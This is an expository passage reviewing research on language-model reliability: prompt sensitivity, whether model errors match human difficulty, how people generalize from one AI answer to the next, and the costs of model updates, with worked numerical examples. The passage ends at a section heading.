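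A model's average score can stay the same when questions are reworded, even if many of its answers change, because gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose one wording makes a model miss seven questions it would otherwise get right and solve seven it would otherwise miss. Its score does not change, but 14 of its answers do. Someone comparing models can ignore this, but it matters to someone who needs the answer to one of those 14 questions.

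Hua and colleagues' templates changed the instructions and the answer format but not the question itself, and rewording the question may matter more. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) cites studies in which models contradicted their own ethical judgments after slight rewording. It also cites studies in which small changes in phrasing sharply lowered models' scores on tests of reasoning about what other people believe.

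It's also unclear how far the argument undermines Sclar and colleagues' results. They used the kinds of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize, so some of their gaps would probably shrink if a judge read full replies. But Hua and colleagues tested mostly newer models on other benchmarks, so their results don't show how much of the 78-point effect of two colons would remain. The rigid score is also the relevant one for some users. If a firm's software reads only the first word of each reply, a correct answer that starts with the wrong word still fails.

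### Random variation and the effect of wording

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because the software usually picks each next token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Researchers can instead have it always pick the most probable token, which makes the output nearly repeatable. Hua and colleagues did this, so the changes they found came from the templates, not chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues could not use this setting for the o1 models, whose answers to the same prompt varied.

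Always taking the most probable token can exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 52% under one wording and 48% under another, and one wrong answer has the remaining probability. If the software takes the more probable answer, the model is always right under the first wording and always wrong under the second. If it instead picks at random according to these probabilities, the model is wrong about half the time under either wording, and a user would hardly notice the difference between them.

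In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) find that there is no single standard for counting a model's answers as a pass, and that the choice of standard has a big effect on its score. For example, a model that answers a question correctly in 80 of 100 runs passes if the standard is a majority of runs, but fails if it is 90% of runs or every run. They also found that being polite to a model sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and that it was hard to predict which for any particular question.

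Telling random variation from the effect of wording requires several wordings and several runs of each. If *p* is the success rate under one wording and *p̄* is the average over all wordings, the total variance of a single right-or-wrong result splits into two parts:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

The variance in whether a model answers a question correctly has two parts, random variation between runs of the same wording and the effect of wording. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time over ten wordings. The total variance is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the model succeeds in 70% of runs under every wording, all of the variance is random. If it always succeeds under seven wordings and always fails under the other three, all of the variance comes from wording.

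The remedy depends on whether the variation is random or comes from the wording. If it is random, asking five times and taking the majority answer raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. If it comes from the wording, repeating the same question doesn't help, because a user who chose a bad wording will get five wrong answers. Asking in five different wordings and taking the majority answer would be right 92% of the time. A user who doesn't know the cause should therefore reword the question instead of repeating it.

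### What a score on one wording can show

Most tests include only one wording of each question. A question that a model can answer under seven of ten wordings counts as solved if the test happens to use one of those seven. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model can answer 60 of them under all ten wordings and the other 40 under seven. If the wording of each question is picked at random, the model will score about 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88.

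The 88% is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right on such questions when people word them at random. The model can reliably answer only 60 of the questions, though the score is easily read as meaning that it can answer 88. It fails the other 28 questions under three of the nine remaining wordings. If users asked all 88 again in a new wording, it would get about nine of them wrong, or roughly one in ten.

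If a developer tries several wordings and reports only the best score, it overstates the average accuracy users will get, unless they all use the best-scoring wording. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of results over plausible formats, especially when comparing models.

They add that one format can be enough for someone building a product on top of a model. If the product puts every request into the same template, a test with that template measures what its users will get, provided the test requests are similar to theirs. People who type questions into a chatbot have no fixed template, so results from one wording are weaker evidence for them.

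Rewording a question can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing, but not a mistake that the model makes in every wording. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, wrongly favored walking to the car wash in all six wordings that Li and colleagues tried.

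## Whether models fail on what people find hard

Few people have time to reword every question or check every answer, so they tend to check the answers to questions they would have found hard themselves. This works if a model's errors fall on the tasks that people find hard, a property called difficulty concordance. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found only partial concordance, since models made more errors on harder tasks but also made errors on the easiest ones.

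### Five kinds of tasks ranked by human difficulty

The researchers tested three families of models: OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which an open scientific collaboration built. Each family included "raw" models, which had only learned to predict text, and "shaped" ones, which developers had also trained to follow instructions or to give answers that people rated highly.

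The tasks came from five domains. The models had to add numbers, unscramble anagrams, answer questions about where cities are, answer science questions, and transform information, for example by rewriting a date in another format.

Zhou and colleagues used a different measure of human difficulty for each domain. For addition, they counted how many times a digit has to be carried, and for anagrams, the number of letters. They treated questions about little-known cities as harder than questions about famous ones. For science questions, they used people's estimates of difficulty, and for transformations, they combined the length of the text with how much of it had to change. They surveyed people to put these measures on a common scale.

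Moros-Daval (2025) summarizes the study, which she co-wrote, in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*. Besides difficulty concordance, the study measured prompting stability, the opposite of prompt sensitivity, and task avoidance, which is how often a model declines or hedges instead of answering. It therefore classified every response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

### No range of easy tasks without errors

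Difficulty concordance requires the share of tasks a model answers incorrectly to rise with their difficulty for humans. A person who wants to stop checking easy tasks also needs a difficulty level below which that share is close to zero. Moros-Daval calls the range below that level a "safe operating area," where the model either answers correctly or says that it can't.

Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but that no tasks were easy enough for the models to be reliable on them. Moros-Daval gives addition as an example. Early models got sums like 20 + 183 wrong so predictably that nobody trusted them as calculators. Newer models seem able to add 50-digit numbers, so people trust them, but these models can still get 3913 + 92 wrong.

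In 2022, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that the mismatch between what people and models find hard might shrink over time. According to a press release about the study from Universitat Politècnica de València, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the newer models instead improved mainly on hard tasks, which made the mismatch worse.

The newer models also avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 almost never declined to answer, and the models were no more likely to decline when a task was hard. People tend to say "I'm not sure" when a problem is beyond their ability, which is a useful warning to their colleagues, but users of these models seldom got such a warning.

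The newer models were right more often on average, even though the article's title describes them as "less reliable". Their answers also depended less on wording, though a wording that worked on hard tasks could still fail on easy ones. Suppose an early model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a later one gets 70 right, avoids 1 and gets 29 wrong. The later model's answers are more likely to be right (71% compared with 60%), but it also gives nine more wrong ones. If a right answer scores 1, an avoided question 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, the early model scores 30 − 20*c* and the later one 70 − 29*c*. The later model is better unless a wrong answer does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong answer about drug doses could be that harmful, but a bad idea for a birthday party probably isn't.

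### Whether people spot the wrong answers

Errors on easy tasks would do less harm if people noticed them. Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' answers and asked whether each was correct, letting them say if they were unsure. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all* reports that people typically mistook wrong answers for right ones 10% to 40% of the time. People could accept a wrong answer even when they recognized that the task was hard.

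A reviewer who checks only the hard tasks misses some of the errors on them and all of the errors on easy tasks. Suppose a firm gives a model 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and the model gets 5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong. It makes 45 errors on easy tasks and 40 on hard ones. A reviewer who catches three quarters of the errors on hard tasks finds 30 and misses 55 overall, including all 45 on easy tasks.

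Suppose the firm switches to a model that gets 10% of the hard tasks wrong but does no better on the easy ones. It makes 55 errors instead of 85, and 45 of the 55, or 82%, are on easy tasks. The same review now catches only seven or eight errors. The firm is better off, since about 47 errors get through instead of 55, but most of the reviewer's time is now wasted. She may also conclude from finding so few errors that the model hardly makes any.

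### Objections to the study

The models were old by the time the article came out. *Nature* had received it in June 2023, more than a year earlier, as the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll points out in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). He tried the article's example prompts on o1-preview and found a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. His check was informal, but McCoy and colleagues' tests of o1 on ciphers and sorting also found that many of GPT-4's failures had disappeared.

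Zhou and colleagues responded to this concern with a document of extra examples from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. In one pair, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy." It also spent a long time on some very hard tasks, sometimes 100 seconds or more, and then gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it couldn't do them. These examples, which the researchers call anecdotal, show that the newer models could still fail on easy tasks, but not how often. Even if o1-preview solved 99.9% of five-letter anagrams, someone who tried enough of them could find an error like the "mummy" one.

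Another objection is that the study's tasks were unrepresentative. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, says that anagrams, additions and geographical questions are particularly difficult for language models, and he doubts that many people use models for them. Models read tokens rather than individual letters, so a short anagram may be harder for them than it looks. Errors may not be equally common on other tasks, such as easy summaries. But the study does show that models can fail at tasks people find easy, for reasons people wouldn't think of, and users rarely know which of their own tasks are like this.

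Josep Curto of the same university notes that the people who checked the answers were not experts either. An accountant reviewing accounts would probably catch more errors than a member of the public. But many people use chatbots because they don't know a subject well, and for them the study's participants are a fair comparison.

Expecting perfection on easy tasks may also seem unfair, since people make mistakes on them too. For most purposes, an error rate of one in 10,000 would be as good as zero. But by the rule of three, showing that errors are that rare would take about 30,000 easy tasks without an error.

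### Dutch word puzzles

A more recent comparison found a fairly close relation between how hard puzzles are for people and how hard they are for models. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) created puzzles in which three clues point to one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink similar to eggnog, and a lawyer all point to *advocaat*. Three native speakers answered each of the 200 test puzzles and were right 54% of the time overall. The table shows how often four systems solved the puzzles, grouped by how many of the three people solved them.

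| System | No one right (43 puzzles) | One right (47) | Two right (53) | All three right (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 45.4% | 62.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

All four models did better on puzzles that more people solved. Some of the smaller models in the study followed this pattern less closely. The link between human difficulty and model performance is probably stronger than the table suggests, because three people's answers are only a rough measure of how hard a puzzle is. If 60% of people can solve a puzzle, there is a 22% chance that all three will solve it and a 6% chance that none will.

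GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people missed. Van Noord and Voors examined these puzzles and found no single cause. They suggest that the model is better at generating and testing candidate words. Someone who judged the puzzles by human difficulty would have greatly underestimated the model. But it also missed 4.7% of the puzzles that all three people solved.

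These results only partly fit the claim that newer models improve mainly on hard tasks. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, accuracy rose by 41 percentage points on the hardest group of puzzles and 17 on the easiest. But GPT-4o could not have gained more than 22 points on the easiest group, so the fall in errors is the fairer comparison. The share of wrong answers fell by 60% on the hardest group and 79% on the easiest, which means errors are now more concentrated on hard puzzles.

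The study also provides limited evidence about avoidance. The best of the people who did all 200 puzzles failed to solve 78, and left 47 of those blank because no answer seemed good enough. In a comparable run, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve 25 and left seven of those blank, but only because it ran out of tokens. The prompt asked for a single word, which gave the model little encouragement to decline.

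People and models struggled with the same puzzles partly because answers that are common words were easier for both. How often the answer appears in Dutch news correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.45 and with people's at 0.34. How hard people find a task should predict model errors wherever the same feature makes the task hard for both.

### What is hard only for people or only for models

Sentences with several nested clauses are hard for people because they strain memory. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 models questions about seven kinds of confusing sentences. One kind had nested clauses, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat," which was followed by "Who did the student like?" People answered 32% of the questions about these nested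 sentences correctly, and GPT-5 answered 98% correctly.

GPT-5 did much worse on garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation, than on other hard sentences. For example, someone reading "The chef hired last month worked overtime" may at first think that the chef hired someone. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 correctly answered 46.8% of questions about four kinds of garden-path sentences and 93.7% of questions about three other kinds of sentences. People found the two groups about equally hard, answering 25.8% and 32.4% of the questions correctly. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models have more working memory than people but also have trouble discarding a wrong interpretation, though they have not tested this. More reasoning removed most of GPT-5's weakness and raised its overall accuracy across the seven kinds to 88.9%.

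Some of the answers are also debatable. After "The policeman saw the lights were off," the correct answer to "Did the policeman see the lights?" is supposed to be no, but someone could reasonably answer yes.

Amouyal and colleagues found that larger open models ranked the seven kinds of sentences by difficulty more as people did. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.93. With only seven items, the formula is

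ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (7 × 48)

where *d* is the difference between the two ranks of each item. A value of 0.93 means Σ*d*² = 4, so o4-mini's order differed from people's only by two swaps of neighboring items. This sounds impressive, but people's averages ranged only from 13% to 42%, and no kind was significantly harder for them than the others. With other participants the human order could easily have been different. GPT-5's published averages at low effort give a correlation of only about 0.7, so the trend toward human rankings does not simply continue as models get stronger.

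The comparison also put only the people under time pressure. They saw one word at a time, each for 0.4 seconds, and had five seconds to answer. Someone who could reread the sentence would surely do better, so these figures do not measure how hard the sentences are for a person editing a contract.

Other features make a task hard for models but hardly matter to people. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with players of a Japanese quiz app on 3,968 questions. GPT-4o got 95.0% right and people got 41.6%, though people could lose accuracy by buzzing in before the question was finished. GPT-4o was wrong 3.4% of the time when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 12.7% of the time when it had no entry at all. People's accuracy differed by only 1.4 points between these two groups of questions. One question asked for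 a portable light whose name comes from the Greek word for "torch." It was answered correctly by 67% of people, but GPT-4o often got it wrong, answering "torch" instead of "lantern."

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) has much better data on human difficulty, from 10,000 players for each of 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles. Players make words from seven letters and must use one particular letter in every word. Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini were somewhat more likely to miss the words that more people missed, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. But 83% to 91% of people found "data," "loll" and "acai," while the models missed them 94% to 98% of the time. Tuck and Verma think the models overlook words with unusual spelling patterns.

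The word "data" is surely in the models' vocabulary, and their final answers never used a forbidden letter, but they failed to produce the word when given the letters. Some of the people had hints, such as a list of how many words start with each pair of letters, which may have made such words easier to find.

### Deciding what to check

The Dutch puzzles give an estimate of how many errors a reviewer would catch by checking only hard cases. According to the table, GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning gets about 22 or 23 of the 200 puzzles wrong, including about 12 of the 43 that nobody solved. A reviewer who checked only those 43, about a fifth of the puzzles, and recognized every wrong answer would catch about half of the model's errors. The same check would catch only a third of GPT-4o's errors.

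Human difficulty is therefore a useful guide for puzzles like these, but the easy ones still need checking. It is a weaker guide in the Spelling Bee, where even a correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in how the words rank for the model. Researchers found no correlation for ChatGPT on a set of school mathematics questions. Most of these tasks are puzzles and quizzes with short answers, and none of the studies measured human difficulty for long professional work such as drafting a contract.

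A reviewer who doesn't know how well human difficulty predicts a model's errors on her own tasks can check the hard cases and a random sample of the easy ones. In the invented firm, checking 100 of the 900 easy tasks would find about five errors on average. The other 40 would remain, but she would know to expect errors among the easy tasks she hadn't checked.

A model's estimate of which tasks people find hard is a poor substitute for human judgment. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models were not reliably better at estimating how difficult questions are for students. Their estimates tended to agree with each other instead, and the models were poor at identifying their own limits.

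Moros-Daval is working on models that decline to answer when their confidence is too low, for example below 80%. If the confidence figures are accurate, an answer given with exactly 80% confidence is still wrong one time in five. That might be acceptable on a question that users know is hard, but not on 3913 + 92. She therefore judges such rules by how hard people find the questions that models still get wrong, as well as by overall accuracy. A rule that removed errors only from hard questions would raise overall accuracy but leave just as many errors on the easy questions that people don't think to check.

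## How people generalize from one AI answer to the next

People also rely on their sense of which tasks are alike when they decide what to give a model. The BCG consultants may have done this, but nobody asked them what they expected of GPT-4. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a language model had answered one question, then asked how likely the model was to get another one right. They call the rule by which people revise this belief the human generalization function. They argue that a better model can perform worse in practice if this rule leads people to trust it with the wrong questions.

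### Performance on the questions people choose

An ordinary test gives every model the same questions. In use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they believe the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define human-deployed performance as

Σₓ *h*(*x*|*f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

*f* is the model, *x* is a question, and *f*(*x*) is the model's answer. *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *h*(*x*|*f*) is question *x*'s share of all the questions people ask model *f*. Multiplying *t* by *h* and adding up the results over all questions gives the share of right answers among the questions people actually ask. An ordinary test score has the same form, except that the shares are fixed in advance and don't depend on the model.

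In the paper's main example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first gets everything else wrong. The second also gets multivariable calculus right, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user might correctly conclude that the first can only do arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, their human-deployed performance is

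First model: 1 × 1 = 100%

Second model: ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 = 67%

Whether the user is worse off with the second model depends on how much harm a mistake does. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −*c*, the first model is worth 100 and the second 200 − 100*c*. The second is better if a mistake does less harm than a right answer does good. Human-deployed performance is an average per question asked, so the extra 100 right answers don't count in the second model's favor.

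Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for almost any two models where one is at least as good on every question. The better model only has to get some question wrong, and the weaker one some question right. If people ask the better model only the question it gets wrong and the weaker model only the question it gets right, the better one scores 0% and the weaker one 100%. The proof shows only that this can happen. Nobody would choose questions this badly on purpose, and experiments are needed to measure how often people's choices come close.

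### A belief before and after one answer

The survey used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two collections of tests for language models. MMLU covers school and professional subjects such as chemistry and law, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks that its creators picked because models did poorly on them. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, they first estimated how likely a language model was to answer question *x* correctly. They then saw whether a model had answered another question, *x*′, correctly and could revise their estimate, for example from 60% to 70%.

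For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their belief. This is often sensible, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. But a random survey would have spent most of its budget on pairs that had no effect. After each stage of the survey, Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. The final dataset has 18,972 examples, made up of 18,480 single judgments and 492 test pairs that each combine the judgments of at least eight people.

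People changed their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT's average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer to the first question and 0.32 after a right one. A perfectly rational person might do the same, because mistakes are more informative to people who expect success. For example, someone might think a model is equally likely to be a strong one that gets 90% of questions right or a weak one that gets 50% right. They would expect 70% accuracy. By Bayes' rule, a right answer should raise that to about 76%, and a wrong one should lower it to about 57%.

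BERT predicted fairly well which test pairs had changed people's beliefs, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.81. This means that if you pick at random one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT has an 81% chance of giving the higher score to the pair that did. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. The wording of the questions therefore contains information about how people generalize that the task label doesn't contain.

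The figure of 0.81 probably overstates BERT's ability, though. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that an earlier version had rated most likely to change beliefs, and the other third came from the 1% it had rated least likely. These extremes should be easier to distinguish than ordinary pairs. BERT also only had to predict whether people would change their minds, not whether they would be right to.

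One respondent reasoned, "This question is just math, it should know." Another assumed that the model would do badly on two questions because both could be answered by searching online. People evidently had theories about what a language model is, as well as about which questions are alike. How hard a question seemed to them also affected their predictions.

### How GPT-4 came first and last

Vafa and colleagues next asked how well these beliefs matched the performance of eight models. For one pair of questions, let *y* be 1 if the model gets the second question right and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be people's belief that it will get it right. The score is

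*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

If people are 70% confident that the model will answer correctly, a right answer scores 0.7 and a wrong one scores 0.3α, where α is how much more weight wrong answers get than right ones. Vafa and colleagues add up these scores and divide by the highest total the model could have received, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

Each α corresponds to a confidence threshold for using the model. A user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model if *b* is at least α(1 − *b*), or equivalently α/(1 + α). The threshold is 50% when α is 1 and rises to 99% when α is 99, which might suit a question about a drug dose.

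The table gives the scores for six of the eight models, and higher is better.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold but worst at 99%, where even Alpaca, a small model from 2023, did better. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident in larger models and use them where they fail. In MIT's news article about the study, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), co-author Ashesh Rambachan says that improved models "can almost trick people" into expecting success on related questions.

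### What the score measures at a 99% threshold

The reversal appears only at the highest thresholds. At the 90% threshold, GPT-4 was still ahead of every other model. Vafa and colleagues also scored the models by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. By that score, GPT-4 was still the best model at 95% and came last only at 99%.

The 99% column also has little to do with how many questions a model gets right. If *p* is the share it gets right, *B* is people's average belief on those questions, and *D* is their average disbelief (1 − *b*) on the ones it gets wrong, the score is

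[*pB* + α(1 − *p*)*D*] / [*p* + α(1 − *p*)]

For a model that gets 60% right, an α of 99 gives *B* a weight of 0.6 and *D* a weight of 39.6. *D* therefore carries 98.5% of the weight, and the score is nearly the average disbelief on questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people were roughly 62% confident in it on those questions, compared with 61% for Alpaca, which scored 0.392. Users would hardly notice this difference.

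It could also be partly due to chance, since Vafa and colleagues used only 500 pairs of questions and report no error bars for these scores. If GPT-4 had gotten 150 of the 500 wrong, and people's beliefs about those varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average would be 15/√150, or about 1.2 points, nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca. But scores at 99% mostly fall as models get larger, which would be a coincidence if the differences between models were only noise.

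This trend has a simpler explanation than people being misled by large models. People become more confident as they see more right answers, and a better model gives more of them. Suppose people are 65% confident after seeing a right answer and 55% confident after a wrong one, and that success on one question is no evidence of success on the next. Here are the results for a weak model and a strong one.

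| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it gets right | 40% | 80% |
| People's average confidence | 59% | 63% |
| Score at 50% threshold | 0.482 | 0.578 |
| Score at 99% threshold | 0.411 | 0.380 |

Like GPT-4, the strong model does better than the weak one at 50% and worse at 99%. But it makes a third as many mistakes, and people are underconfident in it by 17 points while being overconfident in the weak model by 19. It does worse at 99% only because people are slightly more confident in it on the few questions it gets wrong.

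This invented case does not prove that the real reversal happened the same way, but the real scores were calculated from similar inputs. Vafa and colleagues estimated people's beliefs with BERT instead of using beliefs people had stated about GPT-4 or Alpaca. BERT received the two questions and whether the first answer was right, but not which model had given it. If GPT-4 and Alpaca both got the first question right, the estimated belief about the second was the same for both. Any difference between them had to come from how often they got the first question right and which questions they got wrong.

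No one decided whether to use a model, either; the threshold only sets the weight α. A user who actually required 99% confidence would not use a model on a question where they were 62% confident. Judging by the average beliefs behind these scores, such a user would seldom use any of the eight models.

The study is therefore good evidence that people generalize predictably, but weak evidence that GPT-4 did worse than smaller models in use. People's generalizations did fail in individual cases. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out where one soccer player ended up after a series of swaps. This made people more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question about her teammate, but it got that question wrong.

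### An experiment where the better system did worse

An older experiment, in which people earned money from their decisions, gives better evidence that a more accurate system can produce worse results when people use it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play a game in which an AI labeled objects on an assembly line as defective or not. Players could accept the AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.

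Marvin was initially right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answers earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). But its mistakes followed a pattern. For instance, it might be wrong about every blue square. A player who had learned the pattern could accept its answers about all the other objects and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got an update that made Marvin right 85% of the time. When the update only removed mistakes, so that Marvin was still wrong about small blue squares but right about large ones, players earned more. When it introduced new kinds of mistakes, they earned less than players without an update, because what they had learned was now partly false. A player who knew exactly where the less accurate version failed would earn three times as much as one who blindly accepted the updated Marvin's answers, which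 would earn only 1 cent per object.

In Vafa and colleagues' mathematics example, the better model makes no new mistakes, but real updates often do. Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple credit-risk model on 5,000 cases instead of 200, which raised its AUC from 0.72 to 0.77. But the new version was right on only 66% of the cases the old one had gotten right. A loan officer who had learned when to trust the old version would have had a lot to relearn.

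Marvin was a simulated system whose mistakes followed a simple rule, and players got feedback after every decision. Most chatbot users have neither advantage, but they can often judge an answer by reading it, which the players couldn't do because the correct labels were random. The experiment shows that the effect can happen to real people, but not how often it happens with language models.

### The same rule applied to people and models

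People presumably developed their way of generalizing by dealing with other people, so it should predict human answers better than AI answers. Vafa and colleagues tested this on a small scale, using high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles about the order of three objects. They told respondents that the answers came from both people and AI systems, but not which were which, so respondents had to use the same rule for both. When respondents were at least 70% confident that the next answer would be right, human answers were right more often than AI answers. Human answers were also wrong more often when respondents expected a wrong answer.

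This comparison is the basis for MIT's statement that participants judged people well and language models much worse. It used 585 pairs of questions from two tasks, with human answers from only 15 people, so the result may not hold for other subjects. Rambachan suggests that people may get better at judging language models with experience.

Two of the researchers later studied an inference that works for people, that someone who can define a concept can also use it. A student who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognize one, so teachers often ask for definitions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked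 to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40% when asked to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.55 when the models had to say whether something was an example of the concept. Guessing scores 1 on this scale, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time. The study also assumes that people who can define a concept can use it. This seems right for haikus, but plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy still sit through bad films because they paid for the ticket, so the gap between people and models is probably smaller for such concepts. All seven models are from 2025 or earlier.

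### Later studies of what people expect

No one seems to have published a rerun of the survey with models from 2025 or 2026. But more recent studies address some of its limitations, such as that respondents saw only one answer before revising their beliefs.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people each make 30 decisions about whether to accept an AI's output. The same AI checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers so that its accuracy differed by task. People who ended one task 10 percentage points more confident in the AI than others started the next task 3 to 4 points more confident.

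This can be consistent with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers didn't affect beliefs about other questions, because several answers can add up to an impression of the whole system even if one answer changes nothing. Some people may also trust AI more in every task, which could account for part of the link. Biswas and colleagues found that people who were generally inclined to trust automation started out more confident. They also found that people accepted the AI's output mainly when they believed it was accurate, which supports the assumption that beliefs determine use.

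The survey also helped respondents by telling them whether the first answer was right. Without this information, which users lack if they never check a model's answers, people may learn nothing from its track record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When they found out the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they didn't find out, they followed the consistently right model 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48% of the time.

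Jones and colleagues also compared language models with human advisers. People followed the models' advice 83% of the time and other people's 65% of the time, and a record of good advice increased reliance on the models more than on the human advisers. Vafa and colleagues' small comparison suggests that success on one question is better evidence of success on the next for people than for models. If so, a good record should have increased reliance on the human advisers more. But the two studies used different questions, and the models may have argued more convincingly.

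Vafa and colleagues' respondents didn't know which model they were judging, but most users do. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) tested how this knowledge affects people's judgments by giving 162 people a GPT or Claude model, sometimes under the name of a stronger or weaker one from the same family. People also saw the named model's release year and ratings of its reasoning, speed and creativity. Their evaluations reflected what this information led them to expect more than how well the model performed. So when people know they are using the newest model, its last answer may affect their beliefs less than Vafa and colleagues' survey suggests.

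Even people who choose the right questions may not get the results that a test of the model would predict. The formula for human-deployed performance treats each answer as right or wrong regardless of how the user asks. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people work through 396 MMLU questions by chatting with one of two language models. The models' accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people were when using them. Performance in use therefore depends on how people ask and what they do with the answer, as well as which questions they choose.

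A rerun of the survey with a current model would need many more questions, or harder ones. If the model got 95% of the questions right, 500 pairs would contain only about 25 wrong answers, and the score at a 99% threshold would depend almost entirely on those. The rerun would also be more informative if people chose which questions to give the model and researchers counted the right and wrong answers they received. That would directly test whether a better model can leave its users worse off.

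## How people project human difficulty onto AI

When people predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, they often start from how hard they find it themselves, as some of Vafa and colleagues' respondents did. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection, the assumption that the task features that predict human performance also predict AI performance. In their experiments, projection made people trust ChatGPT too much on easy mathematics problems and too little on hard ones. In theory, it can also lead a firm to use AI for every task or for none when using it for only some would be better.

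### Easy failures and hard successes

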